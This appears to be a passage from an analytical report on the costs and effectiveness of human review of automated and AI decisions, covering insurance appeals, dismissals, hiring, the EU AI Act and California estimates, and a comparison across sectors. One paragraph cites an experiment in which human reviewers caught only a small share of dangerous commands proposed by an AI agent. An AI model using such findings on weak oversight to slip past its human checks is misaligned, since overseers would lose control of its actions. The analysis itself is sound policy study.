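Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. The plans require advance approval for some treatments, and a patient or doctor can appeal a refusal. Some insurers use AI to help assess requests, but the national figures do not separate those decisions from others. The figures can therefore be used to judge how well appeals work, but not how often AI is wrong.

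Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives more recent figures, for non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. The insurers refused 12% of these requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. They did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the following example uses the 2024 figures.

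Out of every 1,000 refusals, people appeal 115 and win about 93. If each review takes half an hour, the appeals take about 58 hours, compared with 500 hours to review every refusal. How many mistakes this cheaper system misses depends on the 885 refusals that nobody appealed:

| Share of unappealed refusals that were mistaken | Mistakes nobody appealed | Share of all mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
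| 80.7%, the same as for appeals | 714 | 12% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 4% | 35 | 72% |

Review on request therefore misses most mistakes if more than about 10.5% of the unappealed refusals were wrong. The true share is probably below 80.7%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The table also counts every successful appeal as a corrected mistake, although some succeed only because the doctor sends a document missing from the original request.

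An audit of a random sample avoids the first of these problems because it does not depend on who appeals. The US health department's inspector general examined 250 refusals from June 2019 and estimated that 13% of refused requests had met Medicare's rules (HHS OIG, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022). At that rate, 1,000 refusals would include 130 mistakes. If all 93 successful appeals were among them, appeals would correct 72% of them, as in the last row. The real share is probably lower, since some appeals succeed on new evidence.

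Michigan is a rare case in which someone checked the decisions that people had not appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 of the fraud findings from that period, and the agency later reversed about 44,100 others. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the mistaken findings.

Appeal success rates also vary widely by type of care. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed refusals for skilled nursing facilities, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. They reversed 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The 95% rate suggests that something is wrong with the first decision, yet people appealed only 18% of the nursing facility refusals. A patient who needs a place as soon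 as they leave hospital may be unable to wait for the result.

The reviewer's incentives may matter too. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% for Medicaid managed care plans and 43% for plans sold on the federal marketplace, neither of which have automatic outside review. KFF notes the inspector general's suggestion that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look at appeals more carefully.

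### Dismissals and rejected job applications

Someone reviewing a proposed dismissal has to read the records behind the software's score, hear the employee's explanation and find out how the employer treated colleagues with similar records.

Little has been published on how long reviews of dismissals take. A reviewer might, for example, spend an hour each on the records, a meeting with the employee, and a meeting with a manager or witness, then two hours comparing similar cases and writing up the decision. At five hours each, reviewing 20 dismissals a year would take 100 hours, which a large employer could easily staff. A disputed case with several witnesses could take much longer.

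A court may examine whether such a review really happened. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. To prove that its staff really made such decisions, a company would need records of what they examined and why they agreed with the software.

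Rejected job applications are harder to review because there are so many of them. If software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter spends ten minutes comparing each rejected application with the job's requirements, the work takes 150 hours, or nearly four weeks for one person. If the recruiter reviews applications only on request and 2% of rejected applicants ask, the work takes three hours. But most applicants never learn why an employer rejected them or how they compared with the people it interviewed, so they have little basis for asking.

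An employer could instead have a recruiter check a random 90 of the rejections, which would take 15 hours. The recruiter should judge each application against written criteria before seeing the software's score. If 18 of the 90 were found to be qualified, the software had probably rejected about 180 qualified people in all. The employer would then have good reason to reopen the other 810 applications before filling the job.

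## Published cost estimates and a comparison across sectors

Official estimates of the cost of human oversight usually give a figure per AI system or per company, however many decisions it makes. They are rarely based on the number of decisions and the minutes each one takes to check, which is how an employer can work out the cost of checking rejected job applications.

### What the EU expected oversight to cost

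The most detailed estimate comes from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out the study for the European Commission while the AI Act was still a proposal. They used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating what a rule costs businesses:

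annual cost = hours per task × times a year × hourly wage + purchases and extra staff

The hours came from standard tables developed by the German government. The wage was €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. The researchers applied the model to an imaginary AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, which they called an "AI unit". A system that cost €340,000 counted as two units.

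| Requirement | Cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2% of the cost of developing the product. Human oversight accounts for about a quarter of the total: €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours spent on hiring, software upgrades and training. The labour figures assume a rate of €32 an hour, which experts at a workshop told the researchers was too low. At €40 an hour, oversight would cost about €9,600.

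Renda and colleagues warned that this part of the estimate was especially uncertain, because they did not know what kind of oversight the law would require. A tenth of a data scientist's time is 200 hours a year at their wage, or nearly four hours a week. That might be enough for someone to supervise a system on the loop. If a person instead had to approve every output, the cost would depend on how much people used the system. The next table assumes one minute per output, at the same €32 an hour:

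| Outputs a year | Hours of review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 167 | €5,333 |
| 100,000 | 1,667 | €53,333 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,667 | €533,333 |

The study's allowance would cover the cost in the first row. In the last row, a year of review costs three times as much as developing the system. Counting in AI units cannot correct for this, because a cheap message filter used a billion times a year would count as one unit or less.

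The estimate for the whole EU has a related weakness. The researchers multiplied the cost per unit by the number of units they expected companies to buy each year. This appears to leave out the cost of continuing to oversee systems bought in earlier years.

They also divided the EU total between 17 sectors, but the results are little help in identifying where review is expensive. Every unit had the same basic cost, and each sector's share depended on its size and how many of its firms used AI. They then reduced the cost for sectors that were better prepared, using the amount of data a sector handles as the measure of preparedness. After this discount, manufacturing had the highest cost, at €1.67 billion in 2025, compared with €434 million for health. By the same measure, the IT industry was by far the best prepared in 2020. But hospitals already had radiologists reading every scan, so they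 may have been readier for human oversight than most software companies.

Certification by an outside assessor would add about €23,000 per product. The researchers allowed the assessor 49 hours, including four to test human oversight. If a reviewer takes two minutes per output, the assessor could watch 120 reviews in those four hours. If a tenth of those outputs contained planted errors, there would be 12 errors, too few to measure accurately the share that the reviewer catches.

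### The dispute over €31 billion

Mueller used these figures in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* to argue that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson, in their own analysis of the Act's costs, describe as a high-profile US lobbyist.

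The think tank CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied its 17% by all the money it expected Europeans to invest in AI. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast for 2021 to 2025 totals €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

CEPS had two objections. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. Companies also do some of the required work already, such as checking that their systems are accurate, so the law adds less than the full 17%. The study's estimates for 2025 show how much each assumption matters:

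| What the estimate covers | Lower market forecast | Higher market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system, with no discount for existing practice | €5.5 billion | €11.4 billion |
| Every AI system, with the discount | €3.5 billion | €7.3 billion |
| 10% of systems, with the discount | €0.35 billion | €0.73 billion |

The last row of the higher forecast adds up to €2.4 billion over five years, about a thirteenth of Mueller's total. Most of the difference comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller agreed that the debate depended on this share.

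CEPS was right about the AI Act, which regulates particular uses of AI rather than whole sectors. But a rule requiring human review of all AI would cover every system, so Mueller's assumption would suit that rule better. Even €11.4 billion would then be too low an estimate, because it is based on a few hours of supervision a week rather than approval of each output.

They also disagreed about the cost to small companies. Mueller put the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000, most of it for a quality management system. This is a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company develops and checks its products. CEPS had estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company that already has such a system avoids most of this cost, and Commission staff said that most companies making AI have one. A start-up building its first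 medical or hiring tool may not have one.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Commission returned to these costs when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), notes that countries were late in appointing national authorities and that the technical standards were also late. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that waiting for the standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year.

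That range assumes that companies' costs would be 34% higher without standards. The figure comes from a survey in which 20% of respondents expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50–80% and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Counting the first group at 80% and the other two at their midpoints gives an average of 34% only if everyone who gave no figure is assumed to expect no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57%, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million.

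The Commission also expected to save companies about €223 million a year by dropping their general duty to make staff "AI literate". It kept the duty to assign human oversight of high-risk systems to trained people. It estimated the savings from four changes, none of which concerned human oversight, so no official figure has yet replaced the €7,764 from 2021.

A newer estimate, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, puts the cost of the state's rules on automated decisions at $447.7 million over ten years for 5,233 businesses, or about $8,600 a year each. The agency estimated that the rules would affect a tenth of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law, a share it based on its own "knowledge and expertise".

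This figure leaves out the cost of most of the human review that a universal mandate would require. The rules cover only technology that makes significant decisions without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, human involvement means a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not apply to a business whose staff do this for every decision, so the estimate excludes those reviewers' wages.

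Reviewing every decision could be cheaper for a small business. If, for illustration, review costs $40 an hour and each decision takes ten minutes, $8,600 pays for about 1,300 reviews a year. A landlord with 200 applicants could have someone read every application for much less than $8,600, but a lender with 100,000 applicants would have to spend far more.

Businesses and privacy groups both criticised the rules. EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* warned that employers could escape them by deciding for themselves that their software did not replace human judgement. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and pointed to the job losses it predicted. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* predicted the loss of 92,000 jobs in 2028 and the creation of 358,000 in 2037. But those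 figures cover a larger package of privacy rules, in which cybersecurity audits account for 71% of the cost and automated decisions only 9%.

### Eight decisions compared

The table below compares the cost of review in different sectors, using eight kinds of decision. None of these estimates makes that comparison. The minutes, hourly costs and values are assumptions, except the 1.8 minutes of remote assistance per driverless trip, which comes from Waymo's figures. The hourly costs for software start just above the Commission's recent figure of €40 for information services and go higher because experts considered the earlier €32 too low. "Value" means the price of the item or service, the cost of the work, or the money the company earns from it.

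| Decision | Minutes per review | Reviewer's hourly cost | Cost per review | Cost compared with value | Time available | Harm of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 1–3 | $150–250 | $2.50–12.50 | 2–8% of a $150 examination | Days | Missed cancer or needless tests |
| Prescription renewal | 2–5 | $100–150 | $3.33–12.50 | 11–42% of a $30 supply | Hours to days | Dangerous drug combination, or no medicine |
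| Code change | 15–60 | $50–100 | $12.50–100 | 2.5–20% of $500 of work | Hours to days | Usually a fixable bug, sometimes an outage |
| Agent's command | 0.1–0.5 | $50–100 | $0.08–0.83 | 17–167% of $0.50 of work | Seconds to minutes | Usually small, sometimes lost data |
| Moderated post | 0.5–2 | $15–30 | $0.13–1 | 13–100 times $0.01 of advertising | Minutes to hours | Lost speech, or harmful material that spreads |
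| Driverless trip | 1.8 (remote) to 40 (safety driver) | $30 | $0.90–20 | 4–100% of a $20 fare | A second or two on the road | Injury or death |
| Trade | 0.17–0.5 | $100–200 | $0.28–1.67 | 3–17 times $0.10 of profit | A fraction of a second | Small, unless the error repeats |
| Dismissal | 120–600 | $40–80 | $80–800 | 0.2–1.6% of a $50,000 salary | Days to weeks | Lost livelihood |

Of the decisions compared, a dismissal costs the most to review but the least relative to what is at stake. A moderated post is among the cheapest to review, but the cost is high relative to the stakes.

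The cost of a review does not show what it costs to stop an error. For that, the error rate and the catch rate are needed too:

cost per error stopped = cost per review / (error rate × catch rate)

A physician who costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes reviewing each prescription renewal costs $6 per review, or 20% of the price of a $30 supply. In Utah's pilot, about 3% of the renewals that the software recommended satisfied neither physician. If all of those were mistakes and a physician would catch 80% of them, stopping each mistake costs $250 ($6 / (0.03 × 0.8)). Review would be worthwhile if one in 40 of the mistakes stopped would otherwise have led to $10,000 of harm, such as a hospital stay.

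If a developer who costs $75 an hour spends 15 seconds reviewing each command an AI agent proposes, each review costs 31 cents. A task with 200 commands would need 50 minutes of review, or $62.50 for $100 of work. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers stop 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, each dangerous command stopped costs about $2,300 ($0.3125 / (0.001 × 0.136)).

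Reviewing a command therefore costs about a twentieth as much as reviewing a renewal, but stopping an error costs nine times as much. Human review of commands is even less cost-effective if software already checks them. Of the 1,053 commands in the same experiment, the testers stopped only six that the automated check would have allowed. If a developer's review added that little in practice, each extra dangerous command stopped would cost about $55,000. That could still be worth paying on a system holding hospital records, but it would hardly be worth paying on a student's project.

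### Why the costs differ so much

Much of the difference comes from volume. An employer that reviews 20 dismissals a year at $300 each spends $6,000. TikTok removed 104 million items in the EU in six months, and approving each removal at 72 cents would cost about €75 million. Each post earns so little that the platform would need the revenue from a very large number of other posts to cover this.

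A shortage of time can rule out review even where the money is available. Reviewing the 4 million trades in Knight Capital's accident at 28 cents each would have cost about $1.1 million, compared with a loss of $460 million. But the orders left in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one at any budget. Renda and colleagues summarise a consultation, held before the AI Act existed, in which some respondents, including companies, warned that human oversight could be harmful in fast trading or when a car has to avoid an accident.

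The supply of qualified reviewers is a bigger problem than their hourly pay. In the table, a radiologist costs about eight times as much per hour as a moderator, but reading a mammogram costs only a few per cent of the price of the examination. A platform can train new moderators in weeks, whereas a country that is short of radiologists has to wait years for more. Requiring radiologists to read more scans would take them away from other patients, and the hourly cost does not include that loss.

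Review can wait until after a decision that is easy to reverse, such as removing a post or making most code changes. An employer can reinstate a dismissed employee, but by then the person may have missed rent payments. Reviewing the dismissal beforehand costs less than 2% of a year's salary, a small expense for reducing that risk.

Whether an organisation pays for review also depends on who bears the harm. Knight Capital lost its own money, which gave it a strong reason to prevent errors. An employer that wrongly dismisses someone may lose little if the person does not sue. A typical five-hour review at $60 an hour would cost $300, which is less than California's new penalty of $500 per violation. But a complicated case could cost $800, the top of the table's range, so an employer that considered only the penalty might skip the review.

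The value column has the same problem, because it shows only what a decision is worth to the company. A post that earns a platform one cent may be a small shop's only advertisement. If a wrongful removal costs the shop $200 in sales, a $1 review costs little compared with that loss, but 100 times what the platform earns from the post. Legislators have the strongest reason to require review in cases like this, although they could instead make the platform compensate the shop and let the platform choose how to avoid mistakes.

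### Costs and savings outside the review budget

The cost of waiting can exceed the reviewer's pay. Companies that adopted coding agents took an average of 10.5 days to merge a change. If a change would save a company $100 a day, that delay costs $1,050, ten times the cost of the most expensive code review in the table. Some of that time goes to corrections and tests, so review causes only part of the loss.

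Caution also causes delays for patients. In Utah's pilot, for every 1,000 renewals that the software recommended, roughly 60 patients waited for a second opinion that agreed with the software. A patient with a week of tablets left would hardly notice the delay, but someone who had already run out might miss several doses.

Some services would disappear. A free platform could not afford to spend up to $1 checking a post that earns it one cent, so it would have to charge users, limit how much they post or close. A prescription service could more easily pass a $6 cost on to patients, but some would then go without, and those with no regular doctor have the fewest alternatives.

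Mandatory review can also strain the reviewers. If people had to approve every removal, moderators would have to watch violent videos that software now deletes before anyone sees them. Shorter shifts would reduce the strain, but the platform would then need more moderators. Renda and colleagues left the annoyance of complying with a rule out of their estimate because it is hard to price.

Review can prevent harm that far exceeds its cost. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people. If an official had spent two hours obtaining real payroll records for each person, at an assumed A$60 an hour, the work would have cost about A$46 million, less than a tenth of the A$475 million in further compensation that the government agreed to pay in 2025. Checking the valid debts as well would have added to the cost.

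Knight Capital could have avoided a $460 million loss if a second technician had spent an hour comparing the firm's servers. Assuming that hour cost $100, the check would pay for itself even if it prevented such a loss only once in 4 million installations. Few checks could prevent a loss this large, and nobody can tell beforehand which installation will go wrong. But the cost of a check like this does not grow with the number of trades, so a firm can afford to do it for every installation.
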